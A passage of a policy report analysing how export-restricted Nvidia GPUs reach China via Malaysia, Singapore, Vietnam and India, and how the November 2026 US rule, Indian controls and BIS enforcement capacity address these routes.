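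Both governments complain that Americans ask for enforcement but withhold the information it requires. Singapore says it first heard of US interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS arrived for a check. By then BIS had known about the unopened boxes at the company's Johor site for nine months. Singapore's police also wanted Supermicro's records to verify what buyers had declared. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Supermicro gave "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI brought little help. By contrast, Supermicro says its cooperation in Taiwan led to arrests.

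Malaysia wants similar information from Nvidia. Johari has urged the company to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them. Nvidia already requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers, so it has at least part of what the ministry wants.

Singapore and Malaysia do not seem to be sharing much information with each other. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia where the servers went. Anwar said in November 2026 that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States about Megaspeed's chips. Both statements can be true if Singapore's request was informal or covered only the Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life servers. But Johari had cited the lack of a formal foreign request as one reason for not investigating Megaspeed's subsidiary, while police in Singapore were waiting for evidence from abroad.

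## Vietnam and India as secondary routes

Vietnam and India barely feature in the prosecutions in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore, and most of what is known about these routes comes from trade records. In September 2026 C4ADS reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, roughly half a percent of what Company-1 spent on Supermicro servers in two years. That total includes Malaysia, so the amount that went through Vietnam and India alone may be smaller.

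### How researchers search trade records

The customs declaration for a shipment lists its date, exporter, importer, tariff code, description, quantity, weight and value. Some countries release these declarations, and data companies collect them into databases that anyone can pay to search. Researchers search the descriptions for names such as "A100" or "H100", discard the false matches and check company registers to find out who owns the traders. The most useful result is a company that appears as both an importer and an exporter of GPUs.

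In 2024, while helping The New York Times with an investigation, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing.

A match shows that someone declared to customs that a named product was going from one company to another on a particular day. It doesn't show what was in the box, whether BIS had issued a licence, or who ultimately used the hardware. A GPU that crosses two borders can also appear twice.

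Shipment descriptions can be misleading. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research group, found a shipment from Malaysia to China labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's range of gaming cards and the H100 is a data-centre GPU. The group suspects an attempt to disguise the goods, but a clerical error seems just as likely, since anyone trying to hide an H100 would have left out the name.

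More often, the shipment description has too little detail. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* reports that a company called Runli advertised 80 B300 servers and said it could send them from Malaysia through Hong Kong to Russia. The data firm WireScreen found records of Runli shipping servers and semiconductors to Russian companies, but the records did not include the maker of the processors, so WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted chips.

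A search by product name would also have missed the GPUs in Operation Gatekeeper, which the exporter allegedly declared as adapters. The method works best on traders who were careless or thought they had nothing to hide. Coverage also varies by country. Hong Kong and Singapore publish trade statistics but not individual declarations, so researchers have to reconstruct their trade from other countries' records.

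### The 50 shipments

The shipments contained A100s, H100s and products based on the AD102 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Nvidia uses the AD102 in its RTX 4090 gaming card and some data-centre cards, so part of the $13.4 million may have paid for hardware less suited to training large models. At the price Earthmade allegedly paid, the whole amount would buy about 48 H100 servers, or some 380 GPUs.

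Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, dominated the imports. Profit New accounted for $8.7 million on a single day in March 2025, nearly two-thirds of the total for all three years. C4ADS describes a consistent pattern, which may be true of the routes, but the volume was very uneven.

The records don't show why Profit New was buying. Tom's Hardware suggests that it was trying to get ahead of tighter US controls in April 2025. This is doubtful, because those controls covered the H20, and A100s and H100s bound for Hong Kong had needed a licence for years. The AI Diffusion Rule is a more likely reason, since other buyers in the region were also hurrying to beat its May deadline.

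Records for some of the high-value shipments lacked a cost, weight, insurance or freight figure, and the declared import value was zero. Blank fields are weak evidence of fraud, since databases often receive incomplete data, but they make the shipments harder to check. An eight-GPU server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so a recorded weight would help show whether a consignment held whole servers or loose boards.

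This route was illegal under US law without a licence, although Tom's Hardware calls it "technically legal". It may have been legal in the countries the goods passed through.

C4ADS also examined six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The buyers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. None of the published findings links a particular chip from Vietnam or India to one of these purchases.

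### Vietnam's factories and licence requirement

Vietnam has a large electronics industry, and companies such as Intel and Amkor test and package chips there. A customs officer would therefore see nothing unusual in a declaration for Nvidia chips flown from Taiwan to Vietnam. Tom's Hardware says these plants provide a good pretext for such shipments.

Testing is a much weaker excuse for the next flight, to Hong Kong. A testing plant normally returns chips to the company that owns them or sends them on to the next factory, and a Hong Kong trading company is neither. Most testing also happens before chips are sold, and the A100 had been on the market since 2020. Repair is a better explanation because faulty boards do travel between countries, but a board sent to Hong Kong for repair still needs a US licence.

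All Eyes on Wagner reports that Etron Vietnam Technologies sent 8 A100s to ELB International in Hong Kong in July 2024 and another 16 in October. According to a press article the group cites, ELB is a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, a Chinese electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai. Etron Vietnam appears to belong to the same business, so the shipments may have been internal transfers. The quantities match one and two standard eight-GPU servers, which suggests working equipment more than test samples.

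C4ADS also names ELB, so its 50 shipments may include these two. If they do, the two investigations do not independently confirm each other.

The shipments to Hong Kong needed a US licence, and so did the earlier delivery to Vietnam if it took place after 17 November 2023. It is unclear when the A100s arrived in Vietnam or whether anyone had a licence for them.

The licence requirement lets BIS check shipments to Vietnam in a way it can't for India. Every restricted GPU that lawfully entered Vietnam under the requirement should be covered by a licence in BIS's files. The agency could compare those licences with the commercial trade records that C4ADS searched, and any delivery without a match would deserve an inquiry. Outside researchers can't do this because the licences are confidential.

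In February 2026, President Trump proposed to consider removing Vietnam from group D:1. Removal would end the requirement unless BIS added Vietnam to the separate list in the November 2026 rule.

In October 2025, Vietnam's government issued a decree on strategic trade control, which creates a licensing system for goods with both civilian and military uses. Vietnamese customs can use it to stop an AI server only if the official lists of controlled goods include such servers. The period C4ADS studied fell almost entirely before the decree.

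### What India's control list covers

India controls exports through a list called SCOMET, short for special chemicals, organisms, materials, equipment and technologies. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2025) describes it as the national control list for dual-use, military and nuclear-related items. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade handles licences for most of them.

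Until recently, India's SCOMET export control list had no entry specifically for AI chips. According to *SCOMET Update* (Majumder and Srivastava, 2025), Category 7, on emerging technologies, was empty until a government notification of 23 September 2025 added controls, which took effect a month later. The paper compares them with similar measures in the European Union, Britain and Switzerland.

India's *SCOMET List 2025* (Ministry of External Affairs, 2025) controls chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more under entry 7A302, and computers and assemblies that contain them under entry 7A402. India calculates TPP with the same formula as the United States but sets a higher threshold, so several products from the C4ADS shipments fall outside the control.

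| Product | TPP | US threshold of 4,800 | Indian threshold of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Above | Below |
| RTX 4090, which uses the AD102 | About 5,300 | Above | Below |
| H100 and H200 | 15,832 | Above | Above |
| B300 | About 54,000 | Above | Above |

The A100's status is less certain than it appears in the table, because the Indian list appears to contain a mistake. According to a technical note, a chip can reach the threshold of 6,000 by performing 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. But 300 × 16 is 4,800, which is the US threshold. The drafters probably adapted the American text and forgot to change one of its examples. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second, which exceeds the figure in the example but is too few to reach 6,000. An exporter could reasonably rely on the 6,000 figure, and the government could remove the doubt by correcting the note.

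Complete A100 servers may still need an Indian licence for another reason, such as encryption, as some servers do in Taiwan.

For the H100 and faster chips, India's law is stronger than that of several countries with far more known diversion. Singapore's prosecutors must prove that someone lied to a supplier, and Malaysia's permit rule requires officials to show that a chip is of US origin. Indian officials can require a licence without showing either. India's control list also covers used goods, which matters because many H100s will soon be for sale second-hand as data centres replace them.

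### From Mumbai to Malaysia

Indian companies buy A100s from Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary, and the goods come from Taiwan, according to All Eyes on Wagner. The group found in 2024 trade records that Beehive Tech Solutions, a Mumbai company, supplied A100s to several companies in Malaysia.

Early the next year, a Malaysian freight forwarder sent two consignments to a company in Chengdu, China. One was the shipment with the impossible "Geforce" label, and the other was described as an A100 baseboard. All Eyes on Wagner could not identify the Malaysian supplier, so nothing in the records links the Mumbai company's GPUs to those in Chengdu. The six shipments to China that the group found, including those from Etron Vietnam, were worth only $642,060 in total.

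The Mumbai sales were probably lawful. In 2024, sending an A100 from India to Malaysia needed no US licence unless the buyer had a Chinese parent or the seller knew the GPU would go on to China. India had no AI chip control yet. The final flight to Chengdu needed a US licence, but Malaysia's permit requirement began only in July 2025, a few months after the goods had left. The US, India and Malaysia could each have examined their part of the route and found little or nothing to enforce.

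Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that, as of November 2026, Indian authorities had not officially established any case comparable to those in Singapore and Malaysia. This matches the public record, but the record doesn't show how thoroughly anyone has investigated.

### The Indian government's position

India's government presents the country as a trusted buyer. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry, says the new US restrictions do not apply to Indian data centres, according to Pravda.Ru's *US Semiconductor Export Controls Unlikely to Disrupt India's AI Infrastructure*. He is right about most of them, because India is not among the countries that the November 2026 rule adds. But an Indian data centre that supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies would need a licence for its chips, as would any buyer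 with a Chinese parent company.

India has a lot to lose from a smuggling scandal. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to build supply chains less dependent on China. That month, India and the US also issued a joint statement that mentioned "significantly increasing trade in technology products, including GPUs" (Business Today, 2026).

Krishnan also says US officials assured India they would not cut off access to technology once they had provided it (*US assures India technology access won't be revoked once granted*, Hindustan Times). If Washington meant this literally, it has given up some of its leverage should Indian traders become a problem. It could still put individual companies on the Entity List, and an assurance given in a meeting does not bind BIS.

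### How small the flows are

| Case | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Six shipments found by All Eyes on Wagner | $642,060 | Trade records |
| 50 shipments found by C4ADS | $13.4 million | Trade records |
| Keelung, 74 servers | About $30 million to $40 million, at $400,000 to $550,000 a server | Indictment; one confession |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million | Indictment |
| Supermicro and Company-1 | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million sent to China in about three weeks | Indictment; one guilty plea |

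Servers worth $13.4 million would have gone to China in just over half a day at the pace alleged for spring 2025 in the Supermicro case.

The recorded shipments could still be a small fraction of the total. If the records include one dollar in ten, the true figure would be $134 million. The total would match the Supermicro purchases only if the records included about one dollar in 190. Epoch AI's lowest assumed detection rate is 10 percent, but that rate covers smuggling discovered by investigators and journalists by any means. A search for product names in customs data could easily find less.

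C4ADS argues that the problem must extend further because such cases appear in public records. This is only partly convincing, since traders who correctly declare A100s are evidently not trying very hard to hide them, and their behaviour is weak evidence of how many others do hide their goods.

Billions of dollars' worth of GPUs would be hard to conceal completely, even if the shipments were falsely described. The GPUs would first have to reach Vietnam or India, and most would come from Taiwan, whose export statistics showed the surge to Malaysia in early 2025 within months. A similar surge to Vietnam would stand out because Vietnam has fewer large AI data centres that could explain it. In India, where lawful demand is growing quickly, a few hundred million dollars of extra servers could pass as ordinary investment.

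Present evidence indicates that restricted GPUs have gone to China through Vietnam, probably in small numbers, and that Indian companies have taken part in the regional trade. Nothing published so far shows that either country is as important a route as Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

### Whether the trade will move

Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia face the new curbs because they acted as transshipment networks (Hindustan Times, *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, 2026). Smugglers might respond by routing chips through a country the new rule doesn't cover, but the rule has been in force for less than a month and no shipment data yet show this.

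Past cases such as Earthmade's suggest that smugglers prefer destinations for which exporters would not apply for a BIS licence. India now fits that description better than any of the South-East Asian alternatives.

The supply of servers may also shift. Nvidia has reportedly halted deliveries to the same four countries, but not to India or Vietnam, and Dell and Supermicro have announced the halt to their customers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. TechRadar reports that an eight-GPU B300 server was selling for around $1 million on China's grey market in April 2026, so setting up a new route would be worth some effort.

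Vietnam looks less attractive to smugglers for now, because moving there from Malaysia would exchange one licence requirement for another. That would change if Washington removed Vietnam from Country Group D:1 while its neighbours still needed licences, because Vietnam already has electronics factories, Chinese manufacturers and at least one trading link with a Hong Kong importer of restricted GPUs. Any decision to reward Vietnam with easier access should take this risk into account.

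In India, false end-user documents are a more likely problem than Chinese companies renting computing power. The government banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps in 2020 and screens Chinese investment closely, so Alibaba and ByteDance are unlikely to be able to rent computing power there as they have in Johor. A trader with a plausible Indian data-centre project could still order servers and send them elsewhere. Unlike the Mumbai company in 2024, that trader would need an Indian licence to export anything as powerful as an H100, but the requirement will stop only goods that are honestly described or that customs officers inspect.

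Better evidence that the trade had moved to India would be servers leaving the country soon after they arrived, or importers buying far more GPUs than their data centres could power. Rising GPU imports would not be enough on their own, because both governments want those imports to rise.

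## US licensing and enforcement after the November 2026 rule

Since 19 November 2026, a seller has needed a US licence to send an H100 server to most buyers in Malaysia or Singapore, but still does not need one for most buyers in India. This destination requirement is one of the two main parts of the November 2026 rule. The other is a data-centre requirement, which applies anywhere outside the United States and depends on who rents the computing power.

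BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS has to enforce a rule that other agencies wrote. The law firm WilmerHale's guide, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

### Licences for five countries

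The destination requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. It also covers sales within a country, so a distributor in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence to resell a server to a cloud company in Johor. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

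A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in these countries without a licence. Microsoft can therefore equip its own data centre in Johor, while a Malaysian competitor must wait for BIS to grant a licence. In return, BIS receives monthly reports detailing the products. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the duty to report on the recipient, but WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster put it on the supplier.

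BIS previously had no routine record of a server flown from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur. Now every lawful delivery should produce either a licence application or an entry in a monthly report. BIS could add up the servers delivered to one buyer and check whether the buyer has enough electricity to run them, a test that Company-1 in the Supermicro case would probably have failed.

The exception for American companies has a weakness, because several alleged front companies were American, including Hao Global in Texas and Janford Realtor in Florida. A smuggler could set up a similar company, give it a branch in Malaysia and claim the exception. BIS would then depend on somebody noticing that the recipient was implausible.

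### The limit of 12 million TPP

Under the data-centre requirement, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. "Chinese" includes any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, and the same limit applies to Macau and the other D:5 countries. BIS will review applications case by case. American operators are not exempt, so Microsoft would need a licence for chips in Johor if it planned to rent more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba.

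To convert the limit into hardware, divide it by the score of one chip:

number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

An H100 scores 15,832, so a data centre exceeds the limit with its 758th chip. A B200 scores about 36,000, so a data centre using those exceeds it at about the 334th. The table uses scores from the National Law Review.

| Hardware | TPP each | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
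| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758, or 95 eight-GPU servers |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 334, or 42 servers |
| B300 | About 54,000 | 223, or 28 servers |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At the price Earthmade allegedly paid, 95 H100 servers would cost about $27 million. Four racks of B300s cost about half as much, so the limit gets cheaper to reach as chips improve. The limit is also low compared with earlier policy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 95 H100 servers need only about one megawatt before cooling.

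At full speed, 757 H100s would take just over two years to do 10^26 operations. The limit therefore makes the largest training runs impractical, but useful models need far fewer operations. The limit restricts how much capacity a customer can use at once but doesn't cap hours, so a Chinese company could run its 757 chips continuously.

The best-known rental deals far exceed the limit. If the Shanghai start-up INF Tech uses all 32 of Indosat's racks and they hold B200s, it has access to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell GPUs, most of them reserved for Tencent, total at least 540 million TPP. Datasection is a Japanese company, and the requirement applies in Japan just as it does in Malaysia.

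### Linked sites and indirect customers

BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a physical or digital connection, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between them. Unconnected sites count separately. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. It would struggle to train one large model across all ten sites, but each site could run its own copy of a finished model.

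BIS's reading of the 2023 rule can cover some of these smaller rentals, because its test is whether one Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The table applies both tests to a single Chinese customer.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s the customer rents | More than 12 million TPP? | More than half? | Licence needed for this use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No | No |
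| 10,000 | 2,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 700 | No | Yes | Yes, if BIS's reading is right |

Large data centres can therefore serve small Chinese customers more easily than small data centres can.

BIS also counts indirect access. If a Singaporean start-up rents chips to train a model for Alibaba, the computing power counts as if Alibaba had rented it. The same is true if the start-up trains a model for itself and then provides it to a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight. Read literally, this could affect a European developer with one Chinese customer among thousands, so BIS will need to specify how much business with China is enough for the computing power to count.

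### What sellers and data centres have to find out

BIS now expects a server maker to obtain details of the checks that its data centre customer makes on tenants, including whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use, unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping.

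This makes it much riskier for a seller to avoid asking awkward questions, but a buyer can forge a list of tenants as easily as a lease. The data centre's network logs would be harder to fake, though few operators will want to share them.

The licence requirement continues after the chips are installed. If a Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s to serve local banks and a year later wants to rent 800 of them to Alibaba, it needs a licence first, even though the chips don't move. The seller has to warn the buyer of this at the time of sale, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

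Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The rule is stricter on this point than BIS's May 2026 guidance, which did not require data centres to stop using their chips or cut off servicing, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

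The exception for recommender systems could be large. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or videos to show. BIS says they don't pose the same threat, so computing power for them needs no licence if the supplier files a report. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose and cannot generate new content.

ByteDance and Alibaba both run large recommender systems, and a GPU used for one can train a language model later the same day. The data centre's operator could look for signs of training, such as chips exchanging far more data than a recommender needs, but BIS would still rely on the operator to report them.

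### Which gaps the rule closes

| Earlier gap | Effect of the rule | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies could rent any amount of computing power abroad | Narrowed | Rentals under the limit, recommender systems, data centres inside the United States |
| Sales to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand left no record with BIS | Mostly closed for honest sellers | False papers and false US headquarters |
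| Sellers knew little about a data centre's tenants | Narrowed | The data centre supplies the information |
| An operator could take on Chinese customers after installation | Closed on paper | BIS has to find out about the change |
| Exporters could hide chips under a false description | Unchanged | The same checks at ports and airports |

The rule omits American data centres because BIS licenses exports, and a chip installed in Texas has not left the country.

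Had the rule been in force earlier, Company-1 in Bangkok would have needed a licence for its $2.5 billion of servers, and BIS could have questioned the order before Supermicro shipped anything. The rule would have made little difference to Operation Gatekeeper, because the chips already needed a licence and left the United States in boxes that allegedly carried false labels.

The rule changes least for Vietnam, because exports there already needed a licence. The new exception for American companies applies only in the five named countries, which don't include Vietnam, so an American cloud company may now face more paperwork there than in Malaysia.

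India and Taiwan are outside the destination requirement, so a seller can still ship there without a licence or a monthly report. The data-centre requirement does apply there, but it depends on what the seller knows. Flying Tiger, the dealer in the Keelung case, said its 130 servers were for its own use in Taiwan. Under the new rule, Supermicro would have had to ask about the tenants of the supposed data centre. But prosecutors say a Supermicro manager was already coaching the buyer on how to pass the review, and he could have coached it on that question too.

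The United States could add India to the list if the trade moves there, but it would have to weigh this against its promise to increase GPU sales to India. It made no similar promise to Johor's Chinese-backed cloud companies.

Taiwan also gets favourable treatment in a third part of the rule, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from having their own chips made abroad. This part tightens the checks that factories such as TSMC must make on the designers who send them work. Taiwanese designers can still qualify as "authorized", a status closed to designers from Israel and other countries outside the favoured groups.

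### The first effects

Nvidia's reported halt to server shipments goes further than the rule, which allows licensed sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and unlicensed sales to American companies there. Reports of the halt don't mention an exception for American companies. Nvidia's caution is understandable, since a server maker's mistake could now count as knowledge of a prohibited use.

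Some banks that had agreed to finance Aolani's project for ByteDance have also stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance may drop the deal, according to the Financial Times report carried by CNA. Banks are wary because a data centre operator that loses its main tenant may be unable to repay its loans, even if it has broken no law.

"There's this new rule but no guidance on execution," an executive at a cloud company told the newspaper, adding that nobody knew how to apply for the licence. Some of the confusion is about what the deadline requires. According to the newspaper, cloud companies obtain the licence by proving they have no restricted customers, but the rule's text requires it of data centres that do serve such customers and want to continue.

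BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. At that speed, a data centre that applies after 17 December will not have an answer before the deadline.

Some applications also take much longer than the average. Sean Stein, head of the US-China Business Council, says that some of its members' applications have been pending for more than a year. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), an NPR report, cites one current and two former BIS employees who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, screens every application himself for fear of a wrong decision. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, or more than 120 every working day. If Kessler screens them all, he can't spend long on each, and the new rule will add more.

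BIS's exporter services office handled 35,516 telephone calls and emails in the 2025 fiscal year, 4,755 more than the year before, according to BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report*. But Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the department is engaging less with industry as it puts more emphasis on enforcement. This probably most affects companies such as a cloud provider in Johor with no American lawyer.

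### Can BIS regulate a computing service?

US export law covers goods, software and technology, while a data centre sells a service. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit controlled items to the user.

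BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access to chips, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale argues that BIS apparently thought it needed a new law, yet the agency then acted without one.

The government argues that the rule still regulates hardware. An exporter needs the licence to send chips to a data centre that will use them in a particular way, and the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS restrict exports for uses that threaten national security. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", because exporters already needed a licence to send chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. If a data centre later takes on Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, which the act also covers.

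This argument is strong for new shipments but weaker for a change of customer. A court might ask whether a data centre that has always rented out its GPUs has changed their use by renting them to someone new. BIS can reply that its rule defines large-scale rental to Chinese companies as a separate use, and that end-use controls exist to distinguish between different uses of the same hardware.

The 90-day deadline is the hardest part of the rule to defend legally. If a data centre served Alibaba before 19 November and still does, its chips have not moved and their use has not changed. WilmerHale point out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the new licence would lift. BIS seems to recognise this difficulty, because it threatens to restrict future exports, over which it has much clearer authority. A data centre that wants Nvidia's next chips therefore has a strong reason to comply,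 whether or not BIS has the authority to impose the deadline.

BIS's claim about past rentals is also hard to reconcile with its 2009 and 2014 advice. BIS could argue that the advice was about the data centre's service, while the 2023 rule was about the exporter's shipment.

A court may not settle these questions soon. Nvidia, its server makers and the banks already treat the rule as valid, and a cloud company that sued BIS would still need BIS's permission for its next order.

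### The Affiliates Rule is still suspended

The Affiliates Rule extends the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS was due to lift its suspension of the rule on 9 November 2026, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The new date matches the end of the trade truce between the United States and China, which the two governments prolonged in September, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). Whether the rule returns in January therefore probably depends more on the trade talks than on evidence about smuggling.

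The suspension matters less for AI chip sales to subsidiaries of Chinese companies on the Entity List, because these subsidiaries already need a licence if their parent is in China. It leaves a wider gap when the company on the list is based elsewhere. If Megaspeed is really Singaporean, as it says, a new subsidiary in Japan would be neither Chinese nor on the Entity List, and Japan is not one of the five countries. The subsidiary could buy chips without a licence unless the seller knew that they were for Megaspeed itself or for large-scale rental to Chinese companies.

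### How many people BIS has to enforce the rules

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Special agents, November 2026 | Fewer than 200 |
| Export control officers abroad | 25, with a request for more than 65 |
| End-use checks, fiscal year 2025 | 1,840 in 73 countries |
| Licence applications, 2025 | About 30,500 |
| Enforcement funding | $87 million in fiscal year 2025; $122 million before the proposed increase; $301 million requested for 2027 |

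The number of agents comes from The Atlantic, as summarised in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which adds that about a dozen are stationed overseas. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports 25 export control officers at US embassies and consulates. The counts may differ because some officers are not special agents or because some posts are vacant.

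Officers abroad carried out about 1,620 of the end-use checks, or about 88 percent, an average of about 65 a year for each of the 25 officers. The checks cover every kind of controlled good, from aircraft parts to machine tools, so only some could have involved AI servers in Southeast Asia. Even in China and Hong Kong, officers check less than 1 percent of the items exported there each year, according to the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG, 2026).

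BIS made 1,786 of its 1,840 checks after the goods had shipped and only 54 before deciding on a licence. The November 2026 rule makes pre-licence checks much more valuable, because BIS can now send an officer to Malaysia or Thailand to see whether a data centre has a building and a power connection before the servers leave Taiwan. But 54 checks a year is about one for every 565 applications. BIS should move some of its effort from post-shipment checks to pre-licence checks, at least for the largest orders.

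Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, a 91.5 percent increase, with $301 million of it for enforcement. The request would pay for 290 new special agents, but Congress had not approved them by late November. The proposed enforcement budget is much smaller than the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in about three weeks in 2025.

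Commentators disagree about whether the request would also help exporters. *More Guards, No Guides* says it contains nothing to reduce the licensing backlog or improve guidance, while *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* says it includes extra money for engineers to strengthen licence reviews. Both could be right, since engineers could make reviews more expert without making them faster.

BIS has lost experienced staff. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees left the Commerce Department over 18 months, including specialists in semiconductors and export enforcement. The department also moved some BIS agents to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's personal security detail, typically three or four at a time, according to two former officials. Commerce acknowledged the temporary assignments, citing threats against Lutnick, and said it had increased the number of agents.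 Three or four agents are only about 2 percent of the force, and it is unknown whether the assignments hurt any chip case. On 20 November the inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

### Fines and foreign permission

BIS's civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and in February 2026 BIS fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million over exports to a listed company. But David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, says the law's financial penalties are too low to deter violations. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

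For an established server maker, a fine of twice the sale price should be enough if BIS catches even a modest share of violations. Suppose the company earns a profit of 10 percent on a sale. The expected fine exceeds the profit once the chance of being caught and fined in full is above 5 percent:

break-even chance of a fine = profit margin ÷ 2

A front company with a vacant office can ignore a fine of any size, so higher maximum fines would mainly deter large sellers, which can pay them. Deterring those sellers is still worthwhile because smugglers need someone to sell them the servers.

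BIS also needs cooperation abroad, because its officers can't enter a foreign data centre or open a box without the owner's consent. The new licences give BIS more leverage over operators, because it can refuse applicants who won't admit an officer.

BIS has less leverage over governments, despite the rule's threats against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia could respond with minimal cooperation, enforcing its own permit law at the airport but making American officers wait for permission to visit data centres. BIS would then have fewer ways to check compliance with a larger number of licence conditions.

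## What chipmakers and server makers can check

BIS officers, Nvidia and the server makers all need the owner's consent to enter a foreign data centre, but an owner who wants more servers has a strong reason to let the sellers in. Sellers also hold records that BIS has to ask for, including serial numbers, delivery addresses and repair claims.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten checks that could be working within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald based their ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. The table lists the checks a seller could make, roughly in the order it would make them.

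| Check | What it can reveal | Who holds the data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Front companies, listed owners, a Chinese parent | Company registers, data firms, the buyer | Low |
| Space and power | Whether the buyer can run what it orders | The landlord and the power company | Low |
| The buyer's own customers | Large rentals to Chinese companies | The cloud company | Moderate, and intrusive |
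| Site visit with serial numbers | Missing or fake hardware | The seller has the list; the operator has the GPUs | High |
| Warranty and repair records | GPUs in the wrong place, or GPUs that never need repair | The server maker and Nvidia | Very low |
| Location software | The approximate place where a GPU is running | The operator and Nvidia | Low for each GPU |

### Before the sale

Exporters usually collect a buyer's name, address, date of incorporation and accounts, and some compare these with a company register. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add the directors, the addresses where the hardware will run, and everyone who ultimately owns the company, with their percentage shares. Software from firms such as WireScreen can then search for links to organisations on US lists. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check moderately effective, because software with old or incomplete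 data will miss a well-hidden owner.

The check also shows only what a company looks like on a single day. Megaspeed changed owners four days before Nvidia made it an official cloud partner, so its newest owner's name was among the least useful facts about it. A seller would learn more from several years of ownership records and an explanation of where the money for the order came from.

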